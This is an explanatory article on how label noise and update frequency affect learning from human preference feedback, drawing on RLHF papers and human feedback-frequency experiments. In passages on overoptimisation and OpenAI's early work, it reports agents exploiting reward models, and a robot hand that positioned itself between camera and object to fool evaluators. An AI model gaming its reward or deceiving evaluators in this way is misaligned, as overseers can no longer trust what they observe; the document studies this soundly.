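# How update frequency and label noise affect learning from human preference feedback

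## Preference labels, noise and updates: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system, such as a language model or a robot, on human judgements of its outputs. A person picks the better of two outputs, and a training program uses many such choices to make the system produce more of what people pick. The approach suits goals that nobody can write as a formula. Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

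Anyone who trains a system this way has to choose how often to update it as the judgements come in. This choice is difficult because the judgements are unreliable. Annotators misread and guess, and they disagree with one another even when they take care. The question of how often to update is therefore connected to the question of what happens when most of the judgements are noise.

### From two outputs to a score

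A preference label records that a person, or a program standing in for one, chose one of two outputs over the other. Usually, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks on a scale which is better and by how much. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no option for a tie. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. The label is purely relative, so both answers may be correct or both may be wrong.

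A reward model is a network that learns from these labels to give each output a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, apply to language models:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

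Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores of the two outputs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $a$ scores 1.5 and $b$ scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should choose $a$. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores does not change the result.

Training adjusts the network to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, averaged over the labels, where $w$ is the winner and $l$ the loser. In the example, a label for $a$ adds 0.31 to the loss and pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27 (one minus the label's predicted probability). A label for $b$ adds 1.31 and pushes the scores together with a force of 0.73. A mistaken label on a pair that the model already scores correctly therefore moves the scores more than a correct label does, and the scores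 stay stable only because correct labels outnumber mistaken ones.

### From scores to a policy

The policy is the model that produces the outputs. Once a reward model exists, a reinforcement-learning algorithm samples answers from the policy, scores them and raises the probability of those that score well. Without a restraint, this would drive the policy towards odd outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

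$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the two have drifted apart: it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the policy writes, and it is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the answers, and it keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. Annotators compared the outputs of an earlier policy, and nobody has checked the scores much beyond them. The penalty slows the drift away from those outputs, but only new labels can check the scores further out.

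In each round, developers collect labels on the current policy's outputs, update the reward model and update the policy. They often run several rounds, using the improved policy to generate the next set of pairs.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the labels themselves. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, set the two methods side by side. For one label the DPO loss is

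$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with a different score, the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference did. Suppose the policy has made the winner 7.4 times likelier and left the loser unchanged. The difference in scores, multiplied by $\beta = 0.1$, is 0.2. The predicted probability is then only 0.55, so training continues to increase the difference. A wrong label affects the policy directly, and Kim and colleagues note that DPO has a reputation for sensitivity to noise.

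### Where the noise comes from

Some wrong labels are simple mistakes. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examines part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one conversation, a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks what else to try. The annotator chose an answer that kept discussing board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Such mistakes can favor either answer, so they cancel out over many labels.

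When two answers are almost equally good, it is harder to call a label an error. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their score differences for each pair of answers. In one pair, both answers asked a user who wanted a running routine almost the same question, and the average difference was 0.0027. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 54% of the pairs with differences near zero, compared with 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest differences. Reward models trained only on near-tied pairs were no more accurate than chance. Two answers can also be nearly tied because both are bad. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both answers gave harmful advice, and annotators had to pick one because they had no "both are bad" option.

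Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model this kind of noise by assuming that the annotator picks the truly better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward and $\omega$ is the level of uncertainty. With $\omega = 1$, a difference of 2 yields 88% correct labels and a difference of 0.2 yields 55%. The formula is then the same as Bradley–Terry, so near-ties do a reward model little harm, though they also give it little information.

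Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. Yeh and colleagues traced 37% of the disagreement between annotators to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), ranged from 0.50 in law and regulation to 0.35 in the arts. In such cases every label may be right, and a reward model fitted to the pooled labels learns the preferences of whoever did most of the labelling.

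Model rankings based on pooled labels can be stable even when annotators disagree about individual pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on the same pairs of outputs from six language models. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked the six models identically. This agreement was due in large part to the small number of models, since the same level of disagreement would reorder a list of ten models with probability 0.86.

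Systematic error pushes labels in the same direction each time, so collecting more labels does not average it out. Lambert lists several examples, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. If annotators favour length, a dataset ten times larger only gives a more precise estimate of that bias. Inconsistent labels can also be skewed in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Annotators who contradicted themselves more often also gave lower ratings, by about 13 points on average, and excluding the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. These are ratings rather than choices between two outputs, but they make it unsafe to assume that inconsistent annotators add only random noise.

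### Flip rate and random share

The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the true preference. It is often easier to think in terms of the random share, q: the share of labels that are coin flips, on the assumption that all the others are correct. Take 1,000 labels with q = 0.6. Annotators got 400 right on purpose and tossed a coin for 600, of which about 300 came out right by luck. The dataset then holds 700 correct labels and 300 reversed ones, and ε is 0.3. In general

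$$\varepsilon = q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q) \cdot 0 = \frac{q}{2}$$

A dataset in which most labels are random can still have a clear majority of correct labels. ε reaches 0.5 only when every label is a coin flip. Im and Li prove that, in their setting, the trained model's expected error is then also 0.5.

Random flips shrink differences without reversing them. Let $p$ be the probability that an honest record would favour $a$. The noisy record favours $a$ with probability

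$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

In the earlier example, $p$ was 0.73. With $q = 0.6$, the recorded share falls to 0.59, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly puts the two scores 0.37 apart instead of 1. Output $a$ still scores higher, but it takes more labels to be sure.

Both quantities are simplifications. A single ε gives every pair the same error rate, whereas errors are more common on near-ties. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) imitates this pattern by flipping labels more often when two answers have similar scores. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) describe a noisy dataset as a mixture of reliable and unreliable pairs. This resembles the random share, except that their unreliable part also includes poor prompts and plainly wrong labels.

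Random labeling errors cannot explain every disagreement between human labels and a reward function. In two datasets for a simulated robot hand, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60% and 55% of the human labels contradicted the simulator's built-in reward. If people had labeled at random, the figure would be near 50%. In the 60% dataset, people were probably judging something that the built-in reward does not count.

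### How noisy real labels are

Nobody can read ε off a dataset, because the true preference is unknown. Agreement gives an indirect estimate. If two people label the same pair, and each independently reverses the truth with probability ε, they agree with probability

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1-q)^2\right]$$

Wang and colleagues quote the two oldest figures below, which come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The newer ones come from the study of expert judgements described above and from three other papers. *TaP* (2025) compared machine-made labels with people's on 300 prompts, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) covers how AI agents should handle private information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own judgements after three days. The last column gives q, calculated from the formula by treating every judgement as a choice between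 two options.

| Date | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied q | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 49% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | OpenAI's labellers with each other | 72.6% | 33% | Wang and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Annotators with each other | near 80% | 23% | *TaP* |
| February 2026 | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 35% | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
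| June 2026 | Annotators with each other, privacy tasks | 78.1% | 25% | *PrivacyAlign* |
| October 2026 | People with themselves, three days apart | 68.0% | 40% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |

The implied shares are rough estimates. The formula counts honest differences of taste as noise, which raises q, but annotators with the same bias agree even when both are wrong, which lowers it. The self-comparison largely avoids the problem of taste and still gives one of the highest shares in the table, though it rests on few judgements and has a margin of error of more than ten points either way. Its results fit the near-tie explanation, since 73.9% of strong preferences held up on the second occasion, compared with only 58.6% of slight ones.

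Another method scores a public dataset with models trained on it and counts the labels that disagree with the scores. Wang and colleagues' ten reward models gave the rejected answer a higher average score in about 25% of HH-RLHF pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) also reported 25% for HH-RLHF, and 20% for TL;DR, a set of summaries. The match on HH-RLHF is weak confirmation because *RLTHF*'s procedure follows earlier work of the same kind on the same labels.

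In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, which draws on Reddit votes, but only 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Flagged labels may be correct, and the estimate for HH-RLHF ranges from 25% to 39% depending on the method. Pan and colleagues also model each answer separately, so a decent answer that lost to a better one may look mislabelled. For paid annotators, the agreement figures are probably a better guide. They imply an ε of roughly 10% to 25%, which is equivalent to choosing between a fifth and a half of the labels at random.

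### What "update frequency" can mean

The most frequent update in a training run is the gradient step, the small change to a network's weights after each batch of examples. The batch size sets how many labels a step averages over. Pan and colleagues tried batches of 64 to 2,048 for their reward models. Halving the batch size doubles the number of steps in one pass through the data, but the labels stay the same. If each step is small, later steps largely undo the noise in any single step.

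Retraining the reward model is slower because it requires new labels, which people take time to produce. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor lasts six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five.

A team can collect new labels on old outputs, such as answers generated by last month's policy, so collecting labels and refreshing the policy that generates the outputs are separate decisions. On-policy data are outputs sampled from the version of the policy that is being updated, and staleness is the number of updates the policy has had since it generated them. Lambert observes that practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely, for data from the current family of models. He also concedes that the need for such data, which most of the field takes for granted, is not well documented.

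A developer can run many rounds in-house and release a model to users once. But when the labels are users' own reactions, the release schedule also determines which outputs get labels, because users can react only to released versions.

One project can make these updates at very different frequencies, with a gradient step every few seconds, a new reward model every week and a release twice a year. DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, so training on each new batch of labels changes the policy directly.

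### One budget, spent at once or in rounds

Suppose a team can afford N labels. It can collect them all on the starting policy's outputs, train one reward model and optimise the policy once. Or it can split them into K rounds of N/K labels, using the policy from each round to generate the output pairs labelled in the next. If it uses several rounds, it must also decide whether to train each new reward model on all the labels so far or only on those from the latest round. With N = 10,000 and K = 10, the plans compare as follows.

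| Plan | Labels behind the first policy update | Labels behind the last | Outputs that the last labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10,000 | 10,000 (same update) | Starting policy's |
| Ten rounds, all labels | 1,000 | 10,000 | Those of all ten versions |
| Ten rounds, newest only | 1,000 | 1,000 | Latest version's |

Splitting the label budget across rounds makes the early updates less precise. If q is 0.4, only about 600 of the first 1,000 labels carry information, and a reward model trained on this first batch may move the policy in the wrong direction. Later rounds can correct this because annotators then compare the misdirected policy's outputs and mark down their faults. With a single round, if the policy exploits a weakness in the reward model, the dataset has no labels on the resulting outputs to correct it, and the reward model's score can keep rising while true quality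 stalls or falls. This failure is known as overoptimisation.

Retraining the reward model on all labels averages out noise across a large dataset, but by the tenth round nine in ten labels describe outputs from older versions of the policy. Retraining on only the newest labels keeps the data current but leaves every reward model as noisy as the first. Recency weighting is a compromise that gives newer labels more influence than older ones. When a reward model trains only on new labels, older labels still influence it if it starts from the previous round's weights, but not if it starts from scratch.

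A new round of training does not always need fresh human labels. Wang and colleagues adapted their reward model to each new policy's outputs using the original preference data, and report steady improvement over three to four rounds. However, more rounds do not remove every kind of noise. Kim and colleagues point out that repeated DPO renews the prompts and answers but the noise in the preferences persists, and they doubt that more data will remove it. This is too pessimistic for random errors, whose effects cancel out as labels accumulate, but it seems right for systematic errors and real differences of taste.

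The update interval is hard to choose because it has to suit both a changing policy and noisy labels. Each policy update shifts the outputs away from those that annotators compared, so a policy that changes quickly needs fresh labels. Noisy labels are needed in large numbers for each update, but at any moment most of the labels a team has are old. With a fixed supply of labels, a shorter interval makes the labels fresher but the updates less precise. How much precision is lost depends largely on whether the learner keeps what it learned from earlier labels.

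## People who received feedback more often made worse stock decisions

*Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) describes four experiments in which people managed an imaginary stock of goods. When demand fluctuated at random, those who received feedback more often performed worse. More frequent feedback should not hurt a learner that keeps what it has learned, because it can always wait for several results and average them, but people often fail to do this.

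### The newsvendor task

The experiments use a standard problem from operations research. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless the next day, and customers who arrive after the papers sell out buy nothing. The problem suits experiments because researchers can calculate the best answer and measure how far each participant strays from it.

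Suppose a paper costs the vendor 4 and sells for 10. One more paper adds 4 to the costs for certain and brings in 10 only if it sells, so it is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is above 0.4. The best order $Q^*$ is therefore the quantity that covers demand on 60% of days. With price $p$, cost $c$ and demand $D$, the rule is

$$P(D \le Q^*) = \frac{p-c}{p}$$

If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best order is 60. This is more than average demand because a missed sale costs 6 and an unsold paper only 4. An order of $Q$ earns $6Q - Q^2/20$ a day on average, so an order of 60 earns 180. An order of 50 earns only slightly less, at 175, but an order of 20 or 100 earns just 100.

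Demand on one day has no effect on demand the next, so a vendor who knows the range can ignore yesterday's sales, and one who is still learning it should give every past day the same weight. But people tend to move their order towards the latest demand. Researchers call this demand chasing, a form of recency weighting. In the example, a vendor who orders what customers wanted yesterday earns 133 a day. A vendor who orders the average of the last three days earns 161, and one who orders the average of the last six days earns 168. All three take the latest report at face value, but a report that averages more days contains less noise.

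Chasing yesterday's demand loses more money when demand is noisier. If demand varies only between 40 and 60, the best order earns 276 a day, and a vendor who chases loses 9 of that, or 3%. With the wider range, the best order earns 180 a day, and the same vendor loses 47 of that, or 26%.

Bolton and Katok's *Learning-by-Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* starts from a different error, observed in an earlier study, in which people order close to average demand and adjust too little towards the most profitable quantity. That error costs at most 5 a day here, so chasing is much more expensive.

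### Orders every day, every three days or every six

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* gives the fullest account of the first of the four experiments. Seventy-six students played two 30-day games as retailers of a perishable product, and could not carry unsold stock over to the next period. Some students received a report and placed an order every day, some every three days and some every six. Each report showed the actual demand for each day and the resulting profit, so students with less frequent reports got the same demand figures later and in larger batches.

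Students on the daily schedule earned less than those on either of the slower schedules, and the difference was greatest when demand varied most. This is consistent with the worked example, in which following the latest figure does more harm when that figure is noisier. But the samples were small, with only about 25 students on each schedule if they were split evenly.

Lurie and Swaminathan give two reasons for the result. People who received frequent feedback focused too much on the most recent data, and they did not compare enough information across periods. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because these people also processed the recent data more systematically.

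Forgetting might also contribute to the worse decisions. According to Osman, Glass and colleagues (2017), in *Reward and Feedback in the Control over Dynamic Events*, Lurie and Swaminathan speculated that frequent feedback shortens people's memory of their earlier choices. But Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez (2016), in *The performance effect of feedback frequency and detail*, point out that the reports in the stock experiments also included all of a participant's past actions. People who gave the latest day too much weight still had the earlier days available, which suggests a problem of attention more than of memory.

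In Georgia Tech's *Real-time Business Data Can Hurt Decision-making*, a 2006 press release on an early version of the work, the two researchers advise managers to temper their reactions to the newest figures. They did not tell managers to give up frequent data, and a manager can follow their advice while still looking at the figures every day.

### Whether people really chase demand

It is hard to tell from orders alone whether people are attending to the latest data, because someone who changes orders often can appear to be chasing demand when they aren't. Lau and Bearden (2013), in *Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited*, simulated vendors whose orders were unrelated to past demand. Several of the measures researchers were using still detected chasing far too often.

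A vendor who picks each order at random from the numbers 0 to 100 can appear to chase demand without ever looking at it. After an order of 20, the next order will probably be higher, because most of the numbers are higher. Demand on the day of the low order was probably above 20 too. The vendor's orders therefore move towards the previous day's demand two times out of three. A researcher who expected this to happen half the time by chance would conclude that the vendor was chasing demand.

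Lau and Bearden recommend a simple correlation between each order and the previous demand, which would average zero for the vendor with the hat. Kirshner and Moritz (2020) disagree in *Comment on "Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited"*. They attribute the false positives to autocorrelation, the dependence between successive values in a series, and defend regressions based on partial adjustment. These regressions estimate what fraction of the gap between the last order and the last demand a person closes with the next order.

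Lurie and Swaminathan's main result, that more frequent feedback lowered profits, does not depend on any measure of chasing. Their explanation is less secure. The vendor with the hat and the vendor who copies yesterday's demand both earn 133 a day, so profits cannot show whether daily reports led people to follow the latest demand or only made them change their orders more than they should.

### Seeing results and changing the order

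In the first stock experiment, students received reports and placed orders at the same interval. They placed 30 orders per game on the daily schedule and five on the six-day schedule. The slower schedule might have helped because each report covered more days, or because students had fewer chances to make a bad change.

Changing orders less often would not have been enough by itself to raise profit. The vendor who copies the latest day's demand would still average 133 a day if each order fixed the daily quantity for six days, because good and bad orders would both last six times as long. Profit rises to 168 only if the vendor uses all six days in the report to choose the order. People may also think harder about an order they cannot change for a week, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of a longer report.

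An experiment that isolates the effect of seeing results has to vary the reports people receive and let them change what they do at any time. Casas-Arce and colleagues ran such an experiment outside the laboratory.

### Weekly and monthly reports for repair contractors

Multiasistencia organises home repairs for insurance companies in Spain, using independent plumbers, masons, painters and other tradespeople. In 2013 its call centre began asking customers for a rating from 0 to 10 after a repair. Customers who gave 6 or less counted as unhappy. The firm also introduced a monthly bonus. To earn part of it, a contractor with under 30 repairs in the month could have no unhappy customers, and one with more than 60 could have at most two.

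From May to July, the researchers randomly assigned about 800 contractors to receive one of four kinds of report. The reports came weekly or monthly and gave either the total number of unhappy customers or a list of the jobs with low ratings. Everyone also received the total at the end of the month. A contractor who kept four weekly lists therefore had everything in a monthly list, and had it sooner. Contractors could change how they worked on any job, whichever report they received.

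| Report | Contractors | Unhappy customers, January–April | Unhappy customers, May–July | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly total | 98 | 13.0% | 10.5% | 2.5 |
| Monthly list | 104 | 14.2% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Weekly total | 294 | 14.4% | 10.5% | 3.9 |
| Weekly list | 291 | 14.5% | 11.2% | 3.4 |

All four groups improved, which is unsurprising because the bonus and the feedback were both new. The fall in the monthly-list group was 3.4 points larger than in the monthly-total group, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. During the experiment, the monthly-list group also did significantly better than the weekly-list group. Neither weekly group differed reliably from the monthly-total group. Waiting a month therefore helped contractors who received details of each bad job, but made no clear difference to those who received only a total.

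The small samples in the weekly reports may explain this. The call centre reached about 15 of a typical contractor's customers in a month, or three or four in a week. If each customer has an 11% chance of being unhappy, two out of three weekly reports will contain no unhappy customers. The weekly share of unhappy customers has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, which is much larger than any of the improvements in the table. A contractor who keeps the reports can combine them, but one who reacts only to the latest has almost nothing to learn from and may change a good way of working because of one difficult customer.

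A possible explanation unrelated to noise is that contractors with weekly reports could find out in the second week that they had already lost the month's bonus, and stop trying. Some did seem to do this. Casas-Arce and colleagues therefore looked at the first week of each month, when every contractor had a fresh chance at the bonus. Both groups had by then received the same information, but after a bad final week in the previous month, contractors with weekly reports did worse than those with monthly reports, which lost hope of a bonus cannot explain.

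After bad reports, performance in the weekly groups became more variable. This suggests that contractors were drawing the wrong lessons, because some of their changes would happen to work and others would not. Discouragement might also lower performance, but it should do so uniformly. The researchers conclude that contractors gave too much weight to the latest report, though they accept that the bonus may explain part of the effect.

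The weekly groups of contractors gained no lasting advantage from their less consistent work. Noisy feedback might have prompted them to try new ways of dealing with customers and learn how customers responded. Any benefit would have appeared later, once they knew what worked, but the groups performed alike after July, when the firm sent everyone monthly lists. The newsvendor learns nothing extra from varying the order if demand is visible either way.

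Reports also had no effect on contractors' punctuality or their use of the firm's scheduling device, both of which they could judge for themselves. This supports the view that the reports worked by providing information. If a reminder from head office were enough to make people try harder, both would probably have improved too.

The result needs some caution. Managers expected weekly reports to work best and insisted on sending them to three-quarters of the contractors, so the more successful monthly list was tested on about 100 people over three months. Casas-Arce and colleagues acknowledge that the result conflicts with most earlier studies of feedback at work, which found that more frequent feedback helps, although many of those studies also changed the level of detail or added training. In *Go beyond (your) average*, a field experiment on real-time feedback for sales staff, the gains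 came mainly from employees who usually performed just below average. The performance of the best and worst sellers did not change significantly.

### Motor skills and moving targets

Researchers on motor learning have argued for decades about whether people learn a movement better with less feedback. The guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni and colleagues published in 1984, gives a reason other than noise to prefer less feedback. It holds that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but makes people depend on it, so they do worse when it stops. People who get less feedback should therefore do worse during practice but better in a test a day later.

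McKay and colleagues screened 1,662 articles for *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (2022) to check this prediction. They found no clear evidence for the hypothesis or for better retention with less feedback, according to *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* (Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe, 2026). The title of a related conference paper, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, states a similar result when comparing immediate and delayed tests.

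Wolf and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the newsvendor task, because people had to choose where to aim when their results were partly random. They asked 120 students to move their eyes to a bar on a screen. Students earned points for landing on one half of the bar and lost points for landing on the other. Gains and losses both grew towards the middle, and the losses were twice as large. The best place to aim was therefore further from the middle for students whose eyes landed less consistently.

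The feedback gave students either their score or the position where their eyes had landed. Some students received it after every movement, for that movement alone. Others received the average, range and quartiles for the last 30 movements, either after every movement or once every 30 movements. Each of the six combinations had 20 students.

Students who saw the score for every movement did best, scoring 0.77 standard deviations above those who received a summary every 30 movements and 1.26 above those who received a running summary after every movement. The running summary arrived as often as the individual scores, so frequency cannot explain the larger gap. Students learned more from individual scores than from statistics about 30 movements, even though the summary gave them a better picture of their own accuracy. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries' format may have been too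 abstract.

In a second block of 300 movements, the researchers added random error to the feedback. They shifted each reported landing point by a random distance, with a standard deviation of half a degree on a bar about eight degrees wide. Students with single scores kept almost all of their lead over those with running summaries. Their lead over students with a summary every 30 movements fell to 0.50 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. Noise may have reduced the advantage of frequent feedback here, but it did not reverse it.

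These students also did not overreact as newsvendors seem to. After landing on the penalty side, students with feedback on every movement returned to their usual aim on the next attempt, with no sign of overcorrection. If anything, the group as a whole reacted too little to the noise. The false feedback made them seem less accurate, but they moved their aim only about a third as far from the middle as the added noise required.

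Osman and colleagues had expected less frequent feedback to help, partly because of Lurie and Swaminathan's results. In three experiments, they asked people to keep the output of a changing system close to a target by adjusting its inputs. Some participants saw the exact output after every trial, and others only after every fifth. Those with less feedback controlled the system less well, even though between reports they still received a rough signal of whether they were near the target or far from it. When a system keeps changing, a result from five trials ago may no longer apply, so waiting for more data has a disadvantage that the newsvendor does not face.

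### Where less frequent feedback helped

| Study | When people saw results | When they could change course | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and Swaminathan, first experiment | Every 1, 3 or 6 days | Only when they saw results | Every 3 or 6 days |
| Casas-Arce and colleagues | Weekly or monthly | On every job | Monthly for lists, no clear difference for totals |
| Osman and colleagues | Every trial or every fifth | On every trial | Every trial |
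| Wolf and colleagues, scores only | Every movement or every 30 | On every movement | Every movement, less clearly with false feedback |

Less frequent feedback helped in two tasks, ordering stock and learning what customers like. In both, what people had to learn changed little from one period to the next, or at least the researchers assumed so. Any single result was a poor guide to it. Each of the less frequent reports also combined several results, which did some of the averaging that people were not doing themselves.

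In the eye-movement task, however, feedback after every attempt did at least as well as the alternatives, even though the task was stable and its results were noisy. Frequent feedback seems to do harm only when people also overreact to the latest result. Students with daily stock reports probably did so, as did contractors who had just received a bad weekly report, but students aiming their eyes did not.

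The studies do not give a noise level above which people should receive feedback less often. In the stock experiment the harm was greatest when demand varied most, and the contractors were working from three or four ratings a week, but neither detail can be converted into a flip rate. The demand figures and ratings reflected real events, such as an unusual day's demand or a customer's anger, whereas a flipped label is false. Of these experiments, only the one with false landing points corrupted the feedback itself, and there the people who received it after every movement did no worse than the others.

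## OpenAI's early experiments: retraining during training, then in large batches

The students who managed stock did worse when reports came often, but in the first large experiments that trained neural networks on preference labels, agents did badly when every label was collected at the start. OpenAI ran these experiments between 2017 and 2020, at first with DeepMind. Its researchers began by collecting labels throughout training and ended by collecting them in a few large batches, largely because they struggled to keep labels accurate when collecting them quickly.

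### Labels throughout training or only at the start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Three processes ran in parallel, without waiting for one another. In the first, the policy acted and learned to earn more of the reward predicted by a reward model. The second picked pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person, and the third fitted the reward model to the person's answers. The reward model therefore kept changing while the policy learned from it.

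The researchers collected most labels early because they wanted a good reward model from the start, but they also needed labels later, when the policy reached new situations. For the robots, a quarter of the labels were for clips of an untrained policy, and the labelling rate then fell, reaching half its initial level after 2 million frames. On Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, a crude form of recency weighting, so a run with 5,500 labels had dropped nearly half of them by the end.

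To see whether the timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with all the labels collected at the start. For this test, a program generated 700 labels for each robot task and 5,000 for each game, using the task's true reward. These agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play through extremely long volleys. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the true reward, and as the agents' behaviour changed, they reached situations those clips did not cover. Label noise cannot explain this failure, because the labels contained no errors.

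A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), ran a stricter test. It froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. The agents still found ways to exploit these reward models, even though the models had learned from labels given throughout a run. The examples cover one run for each of three games, so they don't show how common the failure is. They do suggest that labelling the later stages of one run is not enough, because another agent may find a different weakness, and no new label will correct it once the reward model is frozen.

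Christiano and colleagues also had people label clips, which took them three to five seconds each. On the robot tasks, human labels were usually 50% to 100% as efficient as perfect ones. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 perfect ones, though each human result comes from a single run. The researchers suggest that human labels did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace. An uneven pace hurts learning because the labels cluster on whatever the policy was doing at the time. On Hopper, one of the robot tasks, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule.

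### An allowance for careless answers

Christiano and colleagues built rater error into the reward model. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which corresponds to a random share q of 0.1 and a flip rate ε of 0.05:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_a - r_b) + 0.05$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. In the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of a wrong choice approaches zero as the gap between the two rewards grows. But people make mistakes even on easy pairs, so in this version the chance is always at least 5%.

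If the reward model scores one clip 6 points higher and a contractor picks the other, the plain formula gives that choice a probability of 0.25%. The label then pulls the two scores together with a gradient of almost 1, the maximum. With the allowance for error, the probability is 5.2% and the gradient is 0.04, so a label that is probably a mistake hardly changes the scores.

The 10% was an assumption. The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for errors on near-ties, and the 10% covers only other errors, so it is not comparable with the larger shares of random answers inferred from agreement rates. The researchers report that the adjustment helped in early experiments, but their published comparisons do not test it separately.

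Allowing for random mistakes does not correct errors that all evaluators make. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which tricked the evaluators. Their mistake was systematic, because anyone watching through the same camera would tend to make it.

### Twenty reward models in one run

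Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, on two style tasks and two summarisation tasks. In the style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a positive or a vividly descriptive way. In the others, it summarised news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Annotators working through Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

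A run consisted of 2 million episodes, in each of which the policy wrote one output and received a score. In the online version, people went on labelling the current policy's outputs throughout the run. A formula fixed how many labels the researchers needed before episode $n$:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right]$$

$N_0$ is the number of labels before policy training begins, and $N$ is the number by the end. With $N_0$ = 10,000 and $N$ = 60,000, for example, the run needs 31,875 labels a quarter of the way through, 47,500 halfway through and 56,875 three-quarters of the way through.

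1. Annotators label outputs of the original language model, and the reward model trains on these labels.
2. The policy trains against the reward model. The system sends out more outputs for labelling whenever the total requested falls below $l(n)$ + 1,000, so annotators always have at least 1,000 requests waiting.
3. If fewer than $l(n)$ labels have come back, policy training pauses.
4. At 19 evenly spaced values of $l(n)$, the reward model trains again.

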